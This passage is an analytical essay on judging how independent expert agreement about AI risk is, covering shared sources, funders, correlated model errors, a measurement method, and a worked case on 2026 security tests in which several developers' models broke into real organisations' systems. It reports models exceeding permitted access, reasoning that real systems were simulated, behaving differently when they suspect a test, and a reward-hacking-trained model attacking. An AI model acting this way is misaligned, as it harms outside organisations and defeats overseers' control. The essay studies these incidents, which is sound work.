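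Professional groups differed more than any demographic groups in these surveys. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The gap between safety researchers and academics is about 1.4 standard deviations, roughly twice Pew's gender gap on a comparable scale. But Field's percentages suggest that the sample included fewer than ten safety researchers, and most of them came from the same Cambridge fellowship programme, to which Field also belonged. Safety researchers are also likely to agree on this question because people choose to work on AI safety partly out of concern about the risks.

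Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues that compared experts with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent. The median was 3 per cent for AI experts and 4.75 per cent for people who study existential risks in general, about twelve times the superforecasters' median. The median for researchers educated in Asia was only twice that for Europeans and North Americans. A panel that combined superforecasters with specialists in existential risk would therefore contain much more disagreement than one that combined nationalities. Each group may still be biased. Superforecasters usually built their records on questions that were settled within a few years, and may underestimate the chance of something unprecedented. People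 who study existential risks may have chosen the subject because they expected such risks to be high.

### The same news and the same tests

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT and other widely reported advances appeared during that time. The respondents could change their minds together without talking to each other, because they had all seen the same products and read the same news.

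Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, described a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but by November expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

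This is a sensible way to respond to new evidence, and the evidence is unusually solid because computers can check many of the new proofs line by line. But applying it to AI research assumes that progress in mathematics will carry over. A computer can quickly tell an AI system whether a proof works, whereas researchers may need months of expensive experiments to find out whether a new idea for building AI works. If that difference matters a lot, everyone who made the same inference from the same proofs will have predicted progress too early.

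A single remark can have a similar effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Panelists who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one. The statement may have been well founded, but the forecasts that relied on it were not independent evidence of DeepMind's progress.

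Forecasters also rely on the same benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict progress on one benchmark from METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The results are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A well-designed benchmark gives people with different opinions something to agree on, but it can also mislead them all. If the tasks on a test are neater than real work, high scores will make AI seem more useful than it is, and both alarmed experts and optimistic investors will expect too much. If a test leaves out something that AI does well, sceptics and worriers will both underestimate AI.

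Some forecasts have already proved too low. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel's median expert underestimated progress on a coding benchmark. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the combined forecasts in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue. One miss is weak evidence of a common cause, since at least half of any group will usually be on the same side of the truth, but repeated misses in the same direction would be much stronger evidence.

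For the newest AI systems, outsiders often have to rely on safety reports by the companies that built them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues made this complaint about the UN panel's preliminary report. The companies' reports are valuable because they draw on systems and records that nobody else can examine. But if a company's test misses a dangerous ability, a government adviser in Kenya and a professor in Canada who both read the report will miss it too. A badly designed test can also produce a misleading, alarming result, which the experts who worry most about AI would then repeat.

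### Funders, employers and joint authors

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI safety, paid for the AI Impacts surveys. Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. This is a good answer to the charge that the researchers adjusted their results. But funders can also influence a field by choosing which questions to pay for, even when no one is dishonest. If most surveys about AI ask about extinction, it will be prominent in what outsiders know of expert opinion.

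Experts' employers may also affect their views. In Pew's survey, experts at companies were much more confident than those at universities that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. They may know more about what companies do, or may be reluctant to think badly of their own industry. In Grace and colleagues' survey, by contrast, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent among respondents in both universities and industry. Employers seem to influence experts most on questions about the employers themselves, so a panel with many company staff may be more independent on some subjects than on others.

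Joint publications make it easy to count one argument many times. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 others published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They included researchers in Canada, China, Israel and the United Kingdom, but they published a single argument. One of them, Jan Brauner, is also an author of the AI Impacts survey, which cites the article as an example of prominent researchers' concern and then reports that many others share it. The survey adds something new because its respondents gave their own answers, but the groups that produced the two publications overlap.

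Estimates of risk can also pass from one publication to another. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much a society should be willing to pay to avoid a catastrophe caused by AI. Its scenarios use experts' estimates from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. The list runs from 0 per cent for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, through about 50 per cent for Hinton, to almost 100 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction. The paper calls these figures "guesstimates" and makes no prediction of its own, but a reader who found one of them, low or high, in an economic model could still mistake it for a new result.

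### The same AI models as research tools

Researchers now use AI models to search the literature, write code and analyse data, which gives the views of experts all over the world a new common cause. Field's survey is a small example. To find common objections to concerns about AI, Field had Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, extract the main objections and replies from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI researchers. Field then turned the top nine into the statements that respondents rated. Any objection that Claude overlooked could easily have been missing from the survey, whatever the respondents thought of it. Other researchers who used Claude in the same way might overlook the same objection.

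Using models from several companies provides less independent evidence than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, they would match a third of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

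*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. When one model graded others, it tended to favour those that made mistakes like its own. This matters for research on AI risk because developers increasingly use one AI model to test or monitor another. If the first model overlooks a dangerous behaviour, the second may overlook it too, and experts who read the results would then have no sign that anything is missing.

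These studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced, and multiple-choice questions are much simpler than a review of the evidence on AI risk. People who know the subject well can also correct a model's mistakes. But a sceptic and a safety researcher who both ask a model to summarise a debate may now start from summaries that omit the same points, even if they were born on different continents and have never read each other's work.

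## How to measure independent support for a claim about AI risk

An outsider who suspects that experts on AI risk drew on the same summary, test result or argument can ask them what they relied on and compare the answers. This takes far more work than counting nationalities, but it can greatly change the conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that a claim has a 20 per cent probability (odds of 1 to 4) before three reports support it. Each report was four times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Together, the reports raise the probability to 94 per cent if they are independent, but only to 50 per cent if two of them are copies of the first.

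The table lists nine measures in a workable order, since most depend on the results of earlier ones. Demographics come last because they are most useful for finding what the other measures have missed.

| Measure | Data | Calculation | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State one precise claim | Several wordings of the claim | Share of experts who accept each wording | A claim that is easy to check may leave out what worries people |
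| 2. Trace support to original sources | Each expert's reasons and the citations behind them | Number of different original sources | Experts leave out assumptions they have never noticed |
| 3. Compare sources between experts | The original sources and their importance to each expert | Weight that two experts put on the same sources | Sources that look separate can have a common cause |
| 4. Classify methods | The type of each source | Number of types that support the claim without the others | Different methods can rest on the same assumption |
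| 5. Map ties between experts | Joint papers, training, funders, employers | Share of pairs with each kind of tie | Colleagues may use different evidence |
| 6. Collect private estimates | Written answers before any discussion | Spread of answers before and after discussion | Experts may already have read one another |
| 7. Measure error correlation | Past forecasts on questions with known answers | Correlation between two experts' errors | The resolved questions may be unlike the claim |
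| 8. Remove one source at a time | New estimates that ignore each source | Change in the estimate | People find it hard to ignore what they know |
| 9. Look at demographics | Group membership and the results above | Extra agreement within groups after allowing for shared sources | Small groups produce patterns by chance |

### Finding and comparing the sources

A precise claim names an event, a period and an observation that would show whether the claim is true. Suppose 90 of 100 experts accept that AI systems sometimes deceive people, but only 30 accept that AI systems do so to avoid being switched off. Someone who asked them only whether "AI deception is real" would find a consensus without learning which of these claims it supports.

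An organiser can trace the support for a claim by asking each expert which few observations, datasets or arguments would most change their mind if they proved wrong, and then following the citations back to the original source. If an expert cites a news article about a government paper that describes a company's test, the original source is the test.

The simplest way to compare two experts is to calculate the overlap between their sources, as Danchev and colleagues did for biology papers. But this treats every source as equally important. It is better to have each expert divide 100 points among their sources by importance, then add up the smaller of the two scores for each source. Suppose two experts each give 80 points to the same company's test and spread the rest over different sources, two for one expert and three for the other. They share one source out of six, an overlap of 17 per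 cent, but the weighted overlap is 80 per cent. The weighted figure is a much better guide to how far they would go wrong together if the test were faulty. It is not an error correlation, however, so it cannot be used directly in the formula for the effective number of experts.

Most evidence on AI risk comes from four kinds of source. An experiment can isolate a cause, but its setting may be unrealistic. An observed incident is real, but its cause is harder to establish because many things usually differ at once. A forecast can draw on a lot of knowledge, though much of it may come from the other kinds of source. A theoretical argument can apply to systems that nobody has built yet, but it is only as good as its premises. A claim supported by several kinds of source is stronger, provided that each would still support it if the others were wrong.

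A map of ties between experts shows where to look for dependence that their source lists do not reveal. Rules on conflicts of interest usually cover only some of these ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), for example, requires outside assessors of its models to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. A reviewer can meet that standard and still have no evidence of their own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, assessed the company's reasoning solely from the company's own document. The review can reveal faulty reasoning in the document, but not a faulty measurement behind it. Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's, which should let the team check more of the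 original evidence.

### Testing the judgements

An organiser should collect private estimates, with written reasons, before the experts meet. If the estimates range from 5 to 60 per cent before the meeting and from 20 to 30 per cent afterwards, an outsider can learn much more from the earlier estimates about how many separate judgements there were. The range may have narrowed because of good arguments or because people deferred to the chair, and the written reasons help to establish which. The United Nations panel could do this for each of its main findings with little effort.

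Questions with known answers allow a more direct test, because an organiser can check whether two experts tended to err in the same direction. With yes-or-no questions, however, correlating the errors across all the questions can make independent experts look dependent. Suppose that two forecasters toss separate coins to decide whether to give each event a 30 or a 70 per cent chance, and that half the events happen. Their forecasts are independent, but both are always too low for events that happen and too high for events that do not, so the correlation between their errors across all the questions is 0.86. The analyst should calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not, as the definition of evidential independence requires. In this example, both correlations would be about zero.

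The test also needs many questions. With 25 unrelated questions, the estimated correlation between two experts has a margin of error of about ±0.4, and with 400 it is still about ±0.1. Errors of this size matter because a rise in correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the maximum effective number of experts from ten to about three. Averaging over many pairs of experts reduces the error, but only to a limited extent, because many pairs share an expert and surprising news affects many questions at once.

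Removing sources shows how much a consensus depends on each of them. In the opening example, removing any one of three independent reports lowers the probability from 94 to 80 per cent. If two of the reports are copies, removing a copy changes nothing, but removing the original source lowers the probability from 50 per cent to the initial 20. The analyst must therefore remove sources rather than publications. Experts can estimate what they would think without a source, but few people can do this reliably. A better test is to recruit knowledgeable people who have not yet studied the question and give each a file of evidence, omitting one source from a randomly chosen half of the files.

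Demographics can then help find what the tracing missed. Experts may not list an assumption that everyone around them shares, which was Longino's point about invisible assumptions. Suppose the analyst compares only experts with similar sources, specialisms and employers, and women's estimates still resemble one another more than they resemble men's. The women may have had relevant experiences that the men lack, or may understand the question differently, and follow-up interviews could show which. To check whether the pattern is a coincidence, the analyst can shuffle the group labels many times and count how often a difference at least as large appears. This use of demographics gives proper weight to the philosophers' argument about social position, but it would miss any assumption that every group shares.

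### A worked case: break-ins during tests

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In such a test, a model usually attacks a simulated network to find hidden information, so that the developer can assess how dangerous its skills are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. Do the break-ins reflect how companies train such models in general, or one developer's practice?

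This question involves two claims. The breadth claim is that models from several developers will sometimes act on outside systems without permission when a test leaves those systems accessible. The training claim is that something the developers' training methods have in common causes this behavior. Evidence for the breadth claim does not necessarily support the training claim, because something the tests have in common might cause the behavior instead.

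Tracing the reports to their sources shortens the list considerably. Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) and Fortune (2026) all rely on Meta's own account of one event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that appears to list this event twice, as *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026). A reader could easily mistake the entries for separate events because, according to their AI-generated summaries, one involved no damage and the other involved changes to the hacked company's systems. In Google's case, Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, cites the website Ars Technica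 for Google's confirmation of a *Wall Street Journal* story, and these publications all lead back to one set of tests.

The remaining incidents differ in who made the model and who ran the test:

| Whose models | Who built or ran the test | How the models reached outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | They found a way out of a closed environment |
| Anthropic | Irregular | A setup error left the internet open |
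| OpenAI | Irregular | A setup error left the internet open |
| Meta | Irregular | A setup error left the internet open |
| Google | Irregular | A setup error left the internet open |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | The testers allowed internet access on purpose |

A news report that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog links the OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google cases to Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for several developers. OpenAI (2026) adds in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that Irregular reported related incidents at other companies from "the same testing environment". The table's six rows make 15 pairs, of which six share a test environment, four others share a developer, and only five share neither.

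The tests at Irregular may have shared more than open internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic each describe an exercise in which the fictional target had the same name, or nearly the same name, as a real organisation, and a model attacked the real one. Anthropic also notes that none of its four prompts stated which systems were in scope. Its researchers replayed part of one incident with changes to what the model, Claude Opus 4.7, saw. The model took some action on the real organisation's system in 69 per cent of unchanged replays. That fell to 23 per cent when the system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator's instructions forbade access. The instructions therefore had a large effect on this model, and they may have affected other companies' models in the same way.

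They are a weaker explanation for what Claude Mythos 5 did in the incident that most concerned Anthropic. In replays, stronger hints that the outside systems were real made little difference to its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards treating the systems as simulated. In July, the company had described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It now says it relied too much on the models' own statements about what they believed. Experts who formed their view from the July account and never revisited it would all share the same outdated explanation.

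AISI, a British government body that tests advanced models, supplies evidence from a different test design. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. Unauthorised actions against real people or organisations occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of 44 with the other five models. AISI found no resulting harm.

Even these ten runs are not ten independent observations. Some agents left material online that later agents found and used, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public. The model might have behaved differently without it. Which cases count also depends on how the breadth claim is worded. If it covered only successful break-ins, AISI's most serious case would not count, because a person noticed the attempt and stopped it.

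Removing one test environment at a time shows what the breadth claim depends on:

| Environment removed | Developers with incidents left | Environments left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 |
| OpenAI's own | 4 | 2 |
| AISI's | 4 | 2 |
| Irregular's | 2 | 2 |

The claim that more than one developer's models behave this way still holds after every removal, because it needs only one well-documented case from a second developer and there are several. But the evidence about Google's and Meta's models comes entirely from one company's testing environment. An outsider who heard about break-ins by four developers' models and counted them as four separate confirmations would be overconfident about how the models would act in a different kind of test.

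The companies also did not discover the incidents independently. According to Fortune, Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI disclosed an incident. That disclosure affected which incidents became public, but it could not have caused the behaviour, since Google's cases date from May and one of Anthropic's from January.

### What the case reveals about training

To test the training claim, researchers need to give the same task to models trained differently. A shared test design is a weakness when counting confirmations of the breadth claim, but here it rules out differences in the test as an explanation for any difference between the models.

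Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran such a comparison for AISI. They tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, the other four Anthropic models in 8, 1, 0.3 and 0 per cent, and the three OpenAI models in 32, 7 and 0 per cent. Rates varied widely within each company, but the averages were close, at about 14 per cent for Anthropic's models and 13 per cent for OpenAI's, so knowing which company made a model barely helps predict its rate.

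This is strong evidence against blaming one developer's general practice. It also counts against the idea that every current training method leads to frequent break-ins, since some models from both companies never broke in. But the low rates may be misleading. Anthropic's newer models more often suspected that they were being tested, so they might act differently outside a test. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model with the 32 per cent rate, treated the results it received as fake in 89 per cent of runs, so its figure is also hard to interpret. Some models held back mainly because of practical obstacles and might attack more often where an attack is easier.

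Anthropic ran a similar simulation. The table compares its results with AISI's for the four models that appear in both.

| Claude model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: took any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Opus 5 | 1 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 per cent | 33 per cent |

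The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was by far the worst. They disagree widely about the newer models, partly because Anthropic counted a broader range of actions and its automated tester actively tried to provoke them. An outsider should treat the two reports as somewhat less than two confirmations, because both organisations used versions of a testing tool that Anthropic developed, and AISI used a Claude model to run the simulations. AISI (2026) wrote in a blog post that Anthropic performed its analysis "independently", but Järviniemi and colleagues report that the two groups worked closely together and discussed their findings. That was probably the best way to understand a serious incident, but it also made the findings less independent.

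The outside reviews also share a reviewer. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents and is reviewing AISI's. OpenAI engaged METR and the research group Redwood Research to assess the break-in from OpenAI's own test. One experienced team can notice similarities that separate teams would miss, but any blind spot in its methods will affect all three reviews.

The most direct evidence about training comes from an Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained a version of Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it as intended. They then put the model in a simplified simulation based on the break-in from OpenAI's own test. The model carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight released Claude models did. Training can therefore make this behaviour much more likely.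 But the experiment used a deliberately altered model, so it cannot show what caused the real incidents, and when Anthropic looked in Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning, it found no single cause.

The evidence for the training claim consists of one developer's experiment, a comparison of models from two developers, and incidents that fit several explanations. AISI suspects that the cause is training that favours finishing the task, but it had no detailed information about how any of the models were trained. The claim is plausible because the major developers all want models that persist with difficult tasks. Confirming it would require other companies to repeat Anthropic's training experiment on their own models, preferably with a test that neither Anthropic nor Irregular designed.

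Tests at different organisations can also share failings unrelated to the models. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have lumped together incidents with different causes, and that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. The lack of monitoring explains why nobody stopped the models sooner, but not why they acted as they did, so it is compatible with either answer about training.

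### Claims that rest on arguments and forecasts

The claim that AI will cause human extinction is much harder to examine in this way. No one would survive to confirm it by observation. Experiments can test some of its premises, such as whether models resist being switched off, but most of the support consists of theoretical arguments and forecasts based on them. A thousand experts who give similar probabilities may be relying on only a few original sources.

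Breaking the claim into steps makes those sources easier to find. Suppose two experts each give a 10 per cent chance of extinction this century. The table shows how they might have reached that figure.

| Step | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes powerful enough to threaten everyone | 80 per cent | 40 per cent |
| If so, some AI system pursues goals that require disempowering people | 25 per cent | 50 per cent |
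| If so, people fail to stop it and die out | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Chance of extinction | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |

The experts agree on the total but disagree about two of the steps. If the first expert is right that AI will probably become powerful enough and the second is right about its goals, the chance is 20 per cent; if the second is right about power and the first about goals, it is 5 per cent. Their matching totals therefore do little to confirm each other. The break-ins are mainly evidence about the second step, because they show that models sometimes cross boundaries to complete a task. Even there the evidence is weak, because the Claude models were only trying to solve the exercise they had been given.

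Asking experts to set aside one argument is especially useful for claims about AI risk. An organiser could ask what they would estimate if the argument from instrumental convergence turned out to be mistaken. If most of those who now say 10 per cent would say 2 per cent, the consensus rests mainly on that argument, however many people hold it. The organiser could also ask sceptics whether they would keep their low estimates if they assumed that AI will soon surpass the best human researchers.

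Forecasting research also provides records of accuracy, but only on questions that have been resolved. In a tournament that began in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists about both near-term AI progress and extinction. On average, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard that year. The two groups disagreed strongly about extinction but both thought this result unlikely, so their disagreement on one question did not make them independent on another. When the institute reviewed the resolved questions, it found no clear link between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. An outsider therefore cannot yet use short-term accuracy to decide which group to believe about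 extinction.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on evidence that would change their minds. The institute published one on AI risk in 2024, with 22 participants. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Both groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. Neither group moved much towards the other, and one of the best questions they found was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

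That result helps show why the two sides disagree. They had heard each other's arguments at length, so ignorance of those arguments cannot explain most of the remaining disagreement. Their estimates seem to depend more on general expectations about how quickly the world changes and how well people respond to danger. The groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years. The median estimate was 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent among the worried group.

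Agreement is better evidence when it comes from an adversarial collaboration. If both sides approve a test in advance and accept its result, neither can easily have bent the interpretation to suit its prior opinion. But the result still counts as only one source, and a mistake in the test would mislead everyone who accepted it. Participants should record their estimates privately before they start, because by the end they will have shared most of their evidence.

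### Gaming, gaps and uninformed experts

People will try to look independent if funders or governments reward it. An expert could list obscure sources while relying on the famous ones, and a research group could divide one dataset among several papers with different authors. Forecasters who know that an organiser wants variety may exaggerate their differences. Using the measures together can expose some of this. If an expert gives a company's test only 10 of their 100 points but cuts their estimate from 40 to 15 per cent when asked to ignore the test, the points probably understate how much they rely on it. Organisers can also collect the lists of sources before announcing how they will use them.

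Missing evidence is a more serious problem for claims about AI because companies hold so much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR lists the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which kinds are missing, but they still cannot check whether two of METR's findings rest on the same internal dataset.

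Companies also decide what to look for and what to announce. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt that its incidents did not require public disclosure. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs and missed its fourth incident. A later search covered 481 million records of tests, training and other activity. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic had urged other developers to do similar reviews. Until they publish the results of such reviews, the number of incidents per company partly measures how hard each company has searched, and a company with none may have safer models or may not have looked.

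When information about experts' ties or sources is missing, an analyst can report a range instead of treating every gap as evidence of independence. A panel of ten experts has 45 pairs. If 20 pairs are known to share a funder, 10 are known not to, and the other 15 are unknown, the share of pairs with a common funder is between 44 and 78 per cent. If the range is wide, the experts need to disclose more before anyone can assess the panel's independence on that point.

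Experts can also be independent because they know very little. If two people who have never read about AI risk guess at random, their errors will be unrelated, but their agreement is not evidence for the claim. Agreement among people who know slightly more is only weak evidence. Suppose ten independent people each give an opinion that is 1.1 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the claim starts at a probability of 20 per cent, their unanimous support raises it to 39 per cent. A single report that is four times as likely if the claim is true would raise it to 50 per cent.

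The best-informed experts have usually all read the most important studies, so some overlap in what they know is a sign of competence. A panel chosen only for low overlap would tend to include poorly informed people. An organiser can allow for this by first requiring every expert to know the main evidence on both sides, and then looking for differences in what else they know, which methods they use and which premises they doubt. For the break-ins, the panel might include one person who has read the test records, another who has trained models and a third who has built secure test environments.
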